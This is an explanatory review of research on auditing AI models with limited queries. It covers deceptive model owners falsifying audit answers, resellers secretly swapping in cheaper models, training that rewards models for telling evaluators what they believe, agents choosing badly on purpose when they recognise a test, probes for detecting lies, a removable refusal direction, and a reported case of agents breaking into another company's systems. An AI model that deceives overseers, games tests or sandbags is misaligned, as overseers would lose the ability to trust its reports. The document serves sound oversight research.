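Few real models can fit every possible set of decisions, so Godinot and colleagues also simulated a model that stores a limited number of answers and returns "no" for everything else. When the auditor could ask 100 of 1,000 possible questions, the best questions did no better than random ones once the model could store more than 700 answers.

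They then tested linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees, with 500 settings in total. The three datasets covered 395 students, 6,172 criminal defendants and the incomes of 22,268 people. For each setting, they asked about a random 10% of the data and calculated how much the gap could still vary across the version space. They compared this with the model's capacity, measured by how well it could fit random labels.

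The distance grew with model capacity on all three datasets. On the student and income datasets, it came close to 2 for the most flexible models, so the audit had ruled out almost nothing. Linear models and perceptrons gave the owner very little room to mislead the audit on the two larger datasets, but they could still be hard to audit on the small student dataset, where they had few people to fit.

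*Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) presents a method that does not require knowing the model class. The method describes a classifier by its Fourier coefficients, which measure how its output depends on each combination of features. A classifier with 20 yes/no features has about a million of them. The method estimates the gap to within ε using a number of queries that grows roughly as 1/ε², and it still works if the owner changes half of the coefficients. This does not contradict the result for fully flexible models, because an owner who can change any answer can change all of the coefficients.

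Large language models are very flexible, and outsiders usually know little that would narrow the set of possible models. An overseer who wants a guarantee from a small number of queries therefore has to limit what the owner can do after learning the questions.

### Hiding the questions from the owner

An owner who recognises an audit can also falsify the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found. This made the library look cleaner than the advertising on Meta's platforms was.

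Very few false answers are enough to pass a fairness audit. Suppose the overseer asks about 200 people from each of two groups, and the gap is one percentage point above the legal limit. Changing one answer moves the approval rate of that person's group by half a point, so the owner needs to change only two of the 400 answers. In general, the owner has to change at least

(d − L) × n_min

answers, where d is the true gap in the sample, L is the limit and n_min is the size of the smaller group in the sample.

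To catch this, the overseer can include some questions whose true answers they already know, called canaries. Suppose the sample has n questions, k of them canaries, and the owner falsifies m answers. If the owner fails to recognise a canary with probability q, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ.

With two false answers out of 400, five canaries and q = 0.8, this is only 2%.

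The 2026 proposal, called R²esPIR, makes the owner commit to its answers without knowing which of them the overseer will read:

1. The overseer and the owner agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The owner answers all of them and sends the overseer a cryptographic digest of the answers, which makes later changes detectable.
3. The overseer picks a random sample and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in a database without revealing which one.

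In the third step, the overseer sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the entry it wants and 0 everywhere else. The owner multiplies the encrypted list by the table of answers without decrypting the list, which gives an encrypted copy of that entry that only the overseer can read. For a table of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes/no answers, each retrieval took about a millisecond.

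Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculated how often an overseer would catch an owner who wanted to hide half of its gap. The results below are for 50 canaries, and the sample was always half of the candidate set.

| Data and groups | True gap | False answers, questions known | False answers, questions hidden | Caught, questions known | Caught, questions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 16.4 points | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
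| Credit card customers, by gender | 2.8 points | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 0.8 points | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The figures for hidden questions probably overstate the benefit. They come from a theorem that gives a number of false answers sufficient for the owner to pass with a chosen probability, here 80%, but a smarter owner might need fewer. In all three rows, the theorem requires a safety margin larger than the limit itself, so the calculation has the owner remove the entire gap instead of half, which doubles the share of false answers. By a standard approximation, the owner in the first row would need about 94 false answers for an 80% chance of passing, and the overseer would then catch the owner about 75% of the time.

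Detection improves when the owner is uncertain about the sample, because it must then hide more of the gap than it otherwise would. Enlarging the candidate set does not by itself help. The owner must falsify more answers, but they remain about the same share of the total, and the chance that a canary exposes one depends on that share.

The owner also still knows the candidate set, so it can prepare special answers for it and treat real customers differently. Running the model on encrypted questions would remove the need for a shared candidate set, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow and cumbersome for now.

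### Audits of many groups

With more than two groups, the overseer looks for the largest gap between any pair. Sampling each of k groups separately takes a number of queries proportional to k/ε², and the overseer learns little about which people the model treats differently. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) uses another kind of query, in which the overseer submits one person from each group and the owner returns only the differences between the model's decisions about them. For two loan applicants, the answer is 1, 0 or −1.

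From these comparisons, the overseer learns a function that predicts the differences, which can show, for instance, at which incomes the model favours one group. Ajarra and Basu prove bounds on the number of comparisons this takes. Two quantities matter. The Daniely–Shwartz dimension, DS, measures how flexible the possible comparison functions are. The star number, s, measures how many comparisons could each change without affecting the others. If δ is the permitted chance of failure, the number of comparisons must be at least proportional to the larger of

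(1 − 2δ)/(1 − δ) × min(s, 1/(2ε)) and (1 − 2ε − 2δ(1 − ε)) × DS.

The method needs at most a constant times (DS + ln(4/δ))/ε comparisons, where DS is the dimension, and fewer when the star number is small. With ε and δ both 5% and a dimension of 1,000, the minimum is about 800 comparisons and the maximum about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. With a dimension of 10, they are about 9 and 290. An overseer who wants to know where a very flexible model discriminates therefore needs many queries even if the owner is honest.

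Ajarra and Basu also consider an owner who starts falsifying comparisons when the overseer's running estimate reveals a disparity. A modified version of their method still works if the probability p that a comparison is false stays below ½, whatever has happened before. The bounds are the same except for extra terms that depend on p. This condition makes the falsehoods behave much like noise, since the true answer is always the more likely one. The condition excludes an owner who picks certain comparisons and falsifies them every time.

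### Deviations on a small share of queries

An owner may deviate on only some queries. For example, a company that resells access to an expensive language model might secretly send a share ε of requests to a cheaper one. If the overseer can recognise every answer from the cheaper model, one such answer is enough to detect the substitution. The formula for recovering a memorized passage by repeated tries then gives the number of queries needed, with ε as the chance of success on each try. For ε = 1%, a 95% chance of detection takes 299 queries. The number for a 95% chance is roughly 3/ε, so it doubles when the share of diverted requests halves.

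Usually the overseer can recognize only some of the cheaper model's answers. If it can recognize a quarter of them, it needs about 1,200 queries. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5% over 299 queries, the honest model must also produce an answer that looks like the cheaper model's no more than about once in 6,000 answers.

The cost is much higher when no single answer gives the cheaper model away. Suppose the expensive model answers "heads" to a request for a coin toss 50% of the time and the cheaper one 60% of the time. With 1% of requests diverted, the overall rate rises from 50% to 50.1%. The overseer has to detect a shift proportional to ε in an average whose random error shrinks only as 1/√m, so the number of queries grows as 1/ε². Here are the numbers for a 95% chance of detection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in the coin-toss case:

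| Share of requests diverted | Every substitute answer recognisable | Coin-toss rates of 50% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 27,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 2.7 million |

Both rates appear in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), which presents an auditing method called IRIS. The auditor asks a model for random numbers or strings, because different models' outputs deviate from randomness in different ways. A classifier learns these differences from known models, and a small pilot test then sets the query budget before the audit begins.

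Across 17 commercial and open models, the typical substitution took about 64 queries to detect when it affected 5% of requests, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. These figures are close to 3.2/ε, where ε is the fraction of requests affected, so the substitutes must often have produced answers that were rare for the advertised model. They come from a diagnostic that ranks honest and diverted batches of answers. The test that Zhang and colleagues recommend for actual audits guards more strictly against false alarms, and the number of queries it needs grows as 1/ε².

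When 30% of requests were diverted, that test detected the substitution 85% of the time with 80 queries, and its false-alarm rate was 1.7%. These results are for 218 of the 272 possible combinations of advertised model and substitute. In the other 54, the two models were too hard to tell apart, often because they were closely related.

These calculations assume that the owner diverts audit queries as often as ordinary ones. If the owner recognises the audit and sends all of its queries to the expensive model, the audit cannot detect the diversion. Auditors will also miss an owner who misleads on only one subject if they ask nothing about that subject. If 1% of all possible questions concern it, 299 questions chosen at random will probably include at least one.

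### When the model itself gives the misleading answers

An overseer may get misleading answers even if the model's owner cooperates fully, because training may have rewarded the model for giving them. Friedl's June 2026 impossibility theorem concerns whether developers can train a model to report what it believes about things they cannot check.

The theorem treats the world as a set of variables connected by cause and effect. A variable is latent for the developers if they cannot observe it directly. An answer is truthful if it matches the variable's actual value, and honest if it is the value that the model considers most probable. For example, a football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their mistakes, is honest but not truthful.

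In the paper's main example, developers train a model to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. They can reward correct answers about these measurements. Sunshine affects the measurements but does not appear in the reports, so the developers cannot directly reward correct answers about it and can at best reward answers that match their own guess.

Suppose the developers assume that every warm, dry day was sunny. On a warm, dry day when the other measurements indicate cloud, the model would earn its reward by answering "sunny", whatever probability it assigned to sun. Friedl calls a model that always gives the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator. The term generalizes the "human simulator" of Christiano and colleagues, since the evaluator could also be a program.

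One result is that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the model can learn to predict them, every model that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. An honest model would lose reward on the questions the evaluator gets wrong.

The impossibility theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. For example, an engineer might correctly label simple programs as working or broken but miss subtle faults in harder ones. On the simple programs, a model that reports the truth and a model that predicts the engineer's label give the same answers and earn the same reward. If the training method accepts any model that earns the highest reward, it may produce either one. On the harder programs with faults the engineer would miss, the truthful model reports the faults, while the model that predicts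 the engineer's label says the programs work.

The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty from this kind of training, even with more examples of the same kind. However, it does not establish how likely a dishonest model is, and such training might produce honest models most of the time. It also does not apply to methods that favour one of two equally capable models, for example by examining their internals. Developers could also reduce the number of situations in which the evaluator would be wrong by finding ways to check harder cases.

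Friedl's results are more encouraging when developers can check the truth. A model that expects a reward for true answers does best by giving the value it considers most likely, which is the honest answer. However, the framework assumes that the developers and the model describe the world with the same variables. If a model represents the world very differently from people, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

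The theorem is about training and gives no lower bound on queries to a finished model. But to tell an honest model from an evaluation simulator, an overseer needs some questions that the evaluator would get wrong and whose true answers can be found elsewhere, such as in sunshine records from another weather station.

### Random errors and consistent ones

More queries help when a model's errors are random, but not when they are chosen to mislead. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. After about 65 attempts, the majority answer has a 95% chance of being correct. If training has instead made the model give the false answer 60% of the time, the majority answer after 65 attempts has a 95% chance of being false, and further repetition makes the overseer more confident in the wrong answer.

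The same is true of averages. If each answer has random error with standard deviation σ and all the answers are also off by a constant amount b, the expected squared error of an average of k answers is

σ²/k + b².

More queries reduce sampling error but not the bias from falsified answers. If a lender's true gap between groups is 10 points and the model's owner falsifies enough answers to make it look like 2, then 770 queries per group give an estimate of 2 points, give or take 5, and 77,000 give 2 points, give or take half a point. Privacy noise like that in the 2020 census is easier to deal with because it is random and does not favour a particular conclusion.

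Friedl draws a similar distinction for the evaluator's mistakes during training. Honesty may still earn the most reward if the mistakes are random, but if they follow a pattern that the model can learn, the model earns more by exploiting it.

Asking different questions can expose a false answer if the answers contradict each other. A model that falsely reports a sunny day might also report that solar panels produced almost no power that day. But if all the answers come from the same false account, as with a substituted table, they won't contradict each other. Dwork and colleagues could tolerate deliberately false answers only because most answers were roughly right.

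Questions with known answers, or canaries, help because the overseer can recognise a false reply to one of them, so the 1/ε rule applies, which requires fewer queries. If 2.8% of the answers are false, as in the audit of criminal defendants with known questions, 106 canaries have a 95% chance of exposing at least one false answer, provided the owner recognises none of the canaries. However, a model that gives false answers only about things its overseer cannot verify would pass any number of canaries.

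## Evidence other than answers: an agent's choices and a model's internals

A model that gives false answers about things its overseer cannot check may still act on the truth. If a delivery system reports that a bridge is safe but sends its lorries by a longer route to avoid it, its choice of route is better evidence about the bridge than its report. An overseer may also be able to examine the model's internals. Both kinds of evidence change the number of queries needed.

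### Probabilities revealed by choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an overseer can recover what a capable agent has learned about its environment by offering it goals and watching its first move. An agent is a program that takes a goal and chooses actions to reach it. The environment has a limited number of states, and each action leads from one state to the next with a fixed probability. The overseer recovers these probabilities, which are patterns the agent learned from experience, but cannot tell from them which particular experiences the agent had.

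Suppose a warehouse robot sometimes drops the box it tries to lift, and the overseer wants to know the probability of a successful lift. The overseer offers the robot a choice of two goals:

- turn left, then try to lift the box m times and succeed at most k times
- turn right, then try to lift the box m times and succeed more than k times

The robot cannot achieve both, and its first turn shows which one it has chosen. The overseer does not have to wait for the lifts. The full procedure is:

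1. Choose a state, an action, a possible outcome and a number of tries, m.
2. Offer the two goals with k = 1 and note the first move.
3. Raise k by one until the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k". Call this value k*.
4. Estimate the probability of the outcome as (k* − ½)/m.

A competent agent switches near the point where the two goals are equally likely to succeed. If the true probability is 0.35 and m is 20, the chances are:

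| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.5% | 75.5% |
| 6 | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| 7 | 60.1% | 39.9% |
| 8 | 76.2% | 23.8% |

An agent that always picks the more likely goal switches at k = 7, so the estimate is 6.5/20 = 0.325, which is off by 0.025.

The overseer can find the switching point by repeated halving instead of trying every k. With 20 possible switching points, this takes five choices, the minimum under the counting bound for one-bit answers. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 such probabilities, so recovering all of them at this precision would take 10,000 choices, five for each probability.

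### How accurate the estimate is

Richens and colleagues describe an agent's competence with two numbers. Its failure rate, δ, means that it achieves every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps that the agent has to complete in order. Each try adds two steps, taking the action and getting the required outcome, and the opening move adds one, so 20 tries make a goal of depth 41. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

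|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.35, n = 41 and δ = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.12.

The guarantee is cautious. In the example, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 still has to switch at exactly 7. If it chose "at most 6", it would succeed at best 41.7% of the time, which is less than 80% of the 58.3% it could have achieved. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, giving an estimate between 0.275 and 0.375. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the estimate would be between 0.175 and 0.475.

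Extra precision requires very few additional queries. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 in this example, the overseer needs goals with about 2,850 tries, and repeated halving finds the switch among them in 12 choices. But the agent has to be competent at tasks of that length.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that simpler goals also work. The goals above cover every possible sequence of successes and failures, and with 20 tries there are more than a million. Cifuentes has the agent choose between just two sequences, such as eight successes in a row or 20 failures in a row. If the true probability of success is 0.35, a perfect agent prefers eight successes to 20 failures, but 20 failures to nine successes. From those two choices, an overseer can infer that the probability is between 0.346 and 0.365. But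 either run would happen only about once in 5,000 attempts, so the overseer could hardly check by observation whether the agent had chosen well.

### What the theorem assumes

The agent only has to meet the failure rate on the goals used in the proof, which are a short list like the ones above, but it has to meet it on every one of them. It also has to plan ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action may reveal nothing about the probabilities. For example, if every action had the same effect, such an agent could do perfectly well without knowing what that effect was.

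In their experiment, agents learned about a simulated environment of 20 states from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with an average error of 0.031 for the most experienced agents and 0.155 for the least experienced, using goals with up to 600 tries. For the most experienced agents, raising the maximum from 10 tries to 100 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.032, but raising it to 600 hardly reduced it further.

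The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. They planned with an internal model of the environment, so their choices could reveal only what that model contained. Richens and colleagues show that the theorem also covers this case. If an agent acts competently according to its own picture of the world, the procedure recovers that picture, whether or not it is correct. This is often what an overseer wants, since the aim is to find out what the model has learned.

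The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the state of its environment and never chooses at random. Cifuentes removes both conditions. Limited sight matters little, because the goals have no deadline and an agent moving at random will eventually return to the box. The agent only has to judge which of the two goals is more likely to succeed. But the goals must still refer to the real state of the environment. If they refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent may not need to know the probabilities at all.

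Random choice has a larger effect. The overseer now looks for the point where "at most k" becomes the more frequent choice, and δ must be below ½. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 and the same 20 tries, the guaranteed error rises from 0.12 to 0.23. Cifuentes treats the frequency of each choice as known, but a real overseer would have to repeat the question to measure it. If the agent picks the better goal 60% of the time, this takes about 65 repetitions for each value of k, as with the yes/no answers in the previous section.

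### An agent that chooses badly on purpose

An agent can hide a probability by tossing a coin to choose which goal to pursue. If it then pursues that goal as well as it can, it succeeds exactly half the time for every k, whatever the true probability is. No strategy can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the agent can conceal everything by giving up at most half of the best possible success rate. This is why Cifuentes needs δ to be below ½.

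An agent could also act on a false probability. If the true value is 0.35 but the agent chooses as if it were 0.7, it switches at k = 14 and the overseer's estimate is 0.675. Its choices are consistent with each other, just like answers from a substituted table, so asking for more choices won't expose the deception.

Unlike false answers, however, false choices make an agent perform worse. At k = 13, this agent would pursue "more than 13 successes", which has a 0.15% chance, instead of the other goal, which has a 99.85% chance. An overseer who made it carry out its choice would almost certainly see it fail. By the theorem, an agent that performs well can misrepresent a probability only slightly.

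That guarantee is hard to use against a suspected liar. The procedure uses only the first move, so the overseer never sees the agent fail. If the overseer lets the robot finish its 20 lifts, they can count the successes instead of relying on the robot's choice. The overseer could instead test the agent's competence on other tasks, but an agent that recognised the procedure's unusual goals as a test could choose badly only on those goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what an agent knows if the agent performs badly, for example because of planning errors.

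Some bad choices are still informative. An agent that always picks the less likely goal also changes its choice at k = 7, but in the opposite direction. The procedure above would stop at k = 1 and give an estimate of 0.025, but an overseer who tried all 20 values of k would see the reversal and could infer the right answer.

The method works best on an agent that has a reason to succeed and cannot tell the test from its ordinary work. So far, Richens and colleagues have demonstrated it only in a small simulated environment.

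### What a look inside is worth in queries

An overseer can read a model's activations instead of watching what it does. In the AuditBench study of planted behaviours, tools that read activations helped less than well-chosen text prompts, but the value of internal access depends on the question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures the extent to which extra queries can replace internal access in three simulated audits.

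In each audit, Goyal and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the overseer. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and its level of access to the target model. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added the probabilities behind the output and then the hidden layers, which are the successive stages of internal computation, starting with the one nearest the output.

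**Fairness.** The probe used 4 to 100 queries to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups. With larger probes, increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Adding access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is unsurprising because the difference in treatment depends only on the classifier's outputs.

**Manipulation.** Here a developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input from the one the overseer had submitted, and the probe had to tell these responses from honest ones. Given only predictions, the probe had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, whether it had been trained on one query per model or 1,400. If a developer reports "yes" for a loan applicant, only somebody who already knows the classifier can tell that the honest answer was "no".

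Access to internals helped. Averaged over the other settings, the AUC rose by 0.08 when the probe was given the raw score behind each prediction, by 0.06 with the last hidden layer and by another 0.05 with the first. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably shows most clearly that the response belongs to somebody else.

The chance-level result is narrow. The probe trained on about 1,000 other classifiers and judged each response separately. More queries gave it more training examples, but it never combined many answers from the classifier under audit. An overseer who combined them might notice that similar applicants had received contradictory decisions. The developer also chose substitute responses that matched the confidence of the honest ones. When Goyal and colleagues instead used the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the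 raw score was enough to detect nearly every substitution.

**Lies.** The third audit used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some of their instructions told them to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such an instruction and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The average AUC was:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
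|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer thus helped more than a thirtyfold increase in the number of transcripts. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less, so an overseer who can negotiate access to a single layer gets nearly all of the benefit. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

The trade-off between more transcripts and more access varied between models. With only the text of the reply, the AUC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers.

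### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

These probes learned from transcripts already labelled as honest or false. An overseer looking for real deception may have no labelled examples of the right kind, so Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on three new types of lie. In one, a model denies knowing something because the user has announced a harmful purpose. In another, it picks a different answer from its usual one, again because of possible harm. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

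With 3,000 transcripts and access to all the layers tested, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on the new types. For the altered answers it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

When the probe used hidden layers, adding more transcripts of the familiar kind eventually lowered its score on new lies. That score held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, while the score on familiar lies kept rising. The score on new lies did not decline comparably when the probe used only the text and output probabilities. Adding hidden layers also lowered the score for the altered answers.

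The probe may have partly learned to detect the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. On Llama, the smallest drop was 0.18, for false self-descriptions, where the instructions can also tell the model to lie. The drop for the altered answers was 0.49. Therefore, 500 transcripts covering several kinds of lie may be more useful to an overseer than 3,000 of one kind.

Real investigators may get much less access than these probes had. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

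### The distance to the nearest false explanation

The experiments above measure how much access helps with particular tasks. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a general lower bound on the number of trials an overseer needs to establish a claim about a model's inner workings.

Here, a network's mechanism, θ, is the rule by which it turns one internal state into the next. A claim is a statement that some quantity calculated from the mechanism exceeds a threshold, for example that a certain component determines the answer on more than 90% of prompts. The overseer has a list of permitted experiments. In each one, the overseer sets up the network in some way, possibly changing its internals, and records a result. A certificate is a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to assert the claim. Its error level, α, is the highest allowed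 probability that an overseer following the rule will assert a false claim.

Suppose θ′ is another mechanism, for which the claim is false. Any result of an experiment may be more likely under θ than under θ′. The logarithm of that ratio, averaged over the results that θ produces, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, and it measures how much evidence one trial provides against θ′ on average. If Pₐ(θ) stands for the probabilities of the results of experiment a, and the overseer spends a share wₐ of the trials on it, the information distance is

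D*(θ) = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ × KL( Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′) ) ].

The minimum finds the false explanation that is hardest to tell from the truth. Strictly, it is a limit, since the false mechanisms may come arbitrarily close to the boundary without reaching it. The maximum picks the mix of experiments that provides the most evidence against that explanation. D* is therefore the evidence per trial against the false explanation that is hardest to rule out, when the overseer experiments as efficiently as possible.

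Any certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. For an error level of 5%, the data have to become about 20 times as likely under the truth as under the best false explanation. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, and each trial contributes D* on average, so the overseer needs at least 3.0/D* trials.

The same formula bounds the number of trials needed to detect a reseller that diverts requests to a cheaper model. Suppose no requests are diverted, every substitute answer would be recognisable, and the overseer wants to certify that the diverted share is below 1%. The nearest false explanation is a share of exactly 1%, and each clean answer provides −log(0.99), or about 0.01, of evidence against it. The bound is 298 trials, close to the 299 calculated earlier. If the overseer can observe only a shift in the rate of heads from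 50% to 50.1%, D* is about two in a million and the bound rises to 1.5 million trials.

### When no number of trials is enough

If D* is 0, an explanation under which the claim is false can match the true explanation's predictions exactly, or arbitrarily closely, for every permitted experiment. A certificate with a 5% error level may assert the claim at most 5% of the time when the claim is false. Since the data look the same when the claim is true, the certificate also asserts it at most 5% of the time in that case. More trials cannot change this.

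He and colleagues construct an exact example with two networks. In one, four noisy units feed back into each other. In the other, signals pass along a chain in one direction. At the moment when the output responds to the input, both networks have the same probability of giving any particular output, so an overseer cannot tell them apart with any number of such input–output trials. Yet the first has 0.28 bits of integrated information, a measure that one theory identifies with consciousness, and the second has none. Recording a single internal unit identifies the network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

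Partial access to internals can leave the same problem. When one unit of a four-unit network was not recorded, the data from single updates could be compatible with any value of integrated information from 0 to 1.13 bits. In another set of networks with several hidden units, even recordings of unlimited length left part of the measure undetermined. But changing one hidden unit once distinguished two networks that had looked the same.

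The condition also applies to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem from the opening section. If the overseer can ask only questions that people can check, D* is 0 for the claim that the model is honest. Measurements of the model's internals could make D* positive if they differ between an honest model and one that predicts what people will believe.

### Claims certified on working models

He and colleagues tested their bound on claims about attention heads, components of a language model that pass information between tokens. In one task, the model completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and stops just before saying who John gave a drink to, so the right answer is "Mary". To test whether a chosen set of heads carries that answer, an experimenter runs a second prompt in which Mary's name is repeated instead of John's, so that the right answer is "John", and copies those heads' outputs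 from the second run into the first. The trial succeeds if the model now ranks "John" above "Mary". The heads are sufficient at a threshold of 90% if the trial succeeds on more than 90% of prompts.

They used seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and up to three tasks for each. A search proposed small sets of heads, and a pilot study estimated how often each set worked. Before the live test, He and colleagues registered 224 claims of the form "at most k heads are sufficient" and predicted how many live trials each would take. They ran 223 of them, leaving out one they predicted would exceed its trial budget, and certified 220. Each certificate took between 32 and about 45,000 live trials, and 89% of the certificates took a number within the predicted range.

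Three of the claims at the 90% threshold show how the cost depends on the distance to the nearest false explanation, here a success rate of exactly 90%. The lower bounds follow from the formula and the success rates that He and colleagues measured afterwards:

| Model and task | Success rate | Lower bound | Trials used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, capital cities | 98.3% | 53 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, names | 94.0% | 293 | 532 |
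| SmolLM2 360M, capital cities | 90.7% | about 11,000 | 14,093 |

The number of trials needed grows as the inverse square of the gap to the threshold. An overseer who doesn't need to establish exactly 90% could therefore save thousands of trials in the last case by claiming only 85%.

Without a certificate, slightly false claims are easy to accept. In a separate test on six smaller models, He and colleagues tried every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and accepted the claim if any set scored above the threshold. This method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. With many candidates, one is likely to score too high by luck. The certificates accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 tests.

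All the certificates together took about 340,000 live trials, while finding and piloting the candidate sets took eight million interventions on stored activations. With planted behaviours, too, finding the right thing to test took more effort than testing it.

A few claims can also use up most of a budget. In simulated audits of ten training runs of another language model, the most demanding 1% of claims accounted for 54% of the total lower bound. According to the theory, the share of true claims left unresolved falls no faster than the inverse square root of the budget per claim, so increasing that budget a hundredfold reduces the share by at most a factor of ten.

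The method also worked on a safety mechanism. Researchers had reported that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in its activations, a pattern that can be removed. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, 120 to 200 live trials were enough to certify that a direction exists whose removal prevents refusal of more than 90% of them. The share of harmful requests refused fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. An overseer who only counted refusals could not have known how easily somebody could switch them off.

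Showing that something is absent takes far more trials than showing that it is present. One example is enough to show that some set of three heads is sufficient, and showing this for Qwen2.5 0.5B on capital cities took 100 trials. To certify that no smaller set is sufficient, He and colleagues had to rule out all 336 single heads, which took 800 trials, and all 56,280 pairs, which took about 114,000, or roughly two per pair. At the same rate, ruling out all 6.3 million sets of three for another task would take more than 12 million trials. An overseer looking for a hidden mechanism also could not be sure that it consisted of attention heads.
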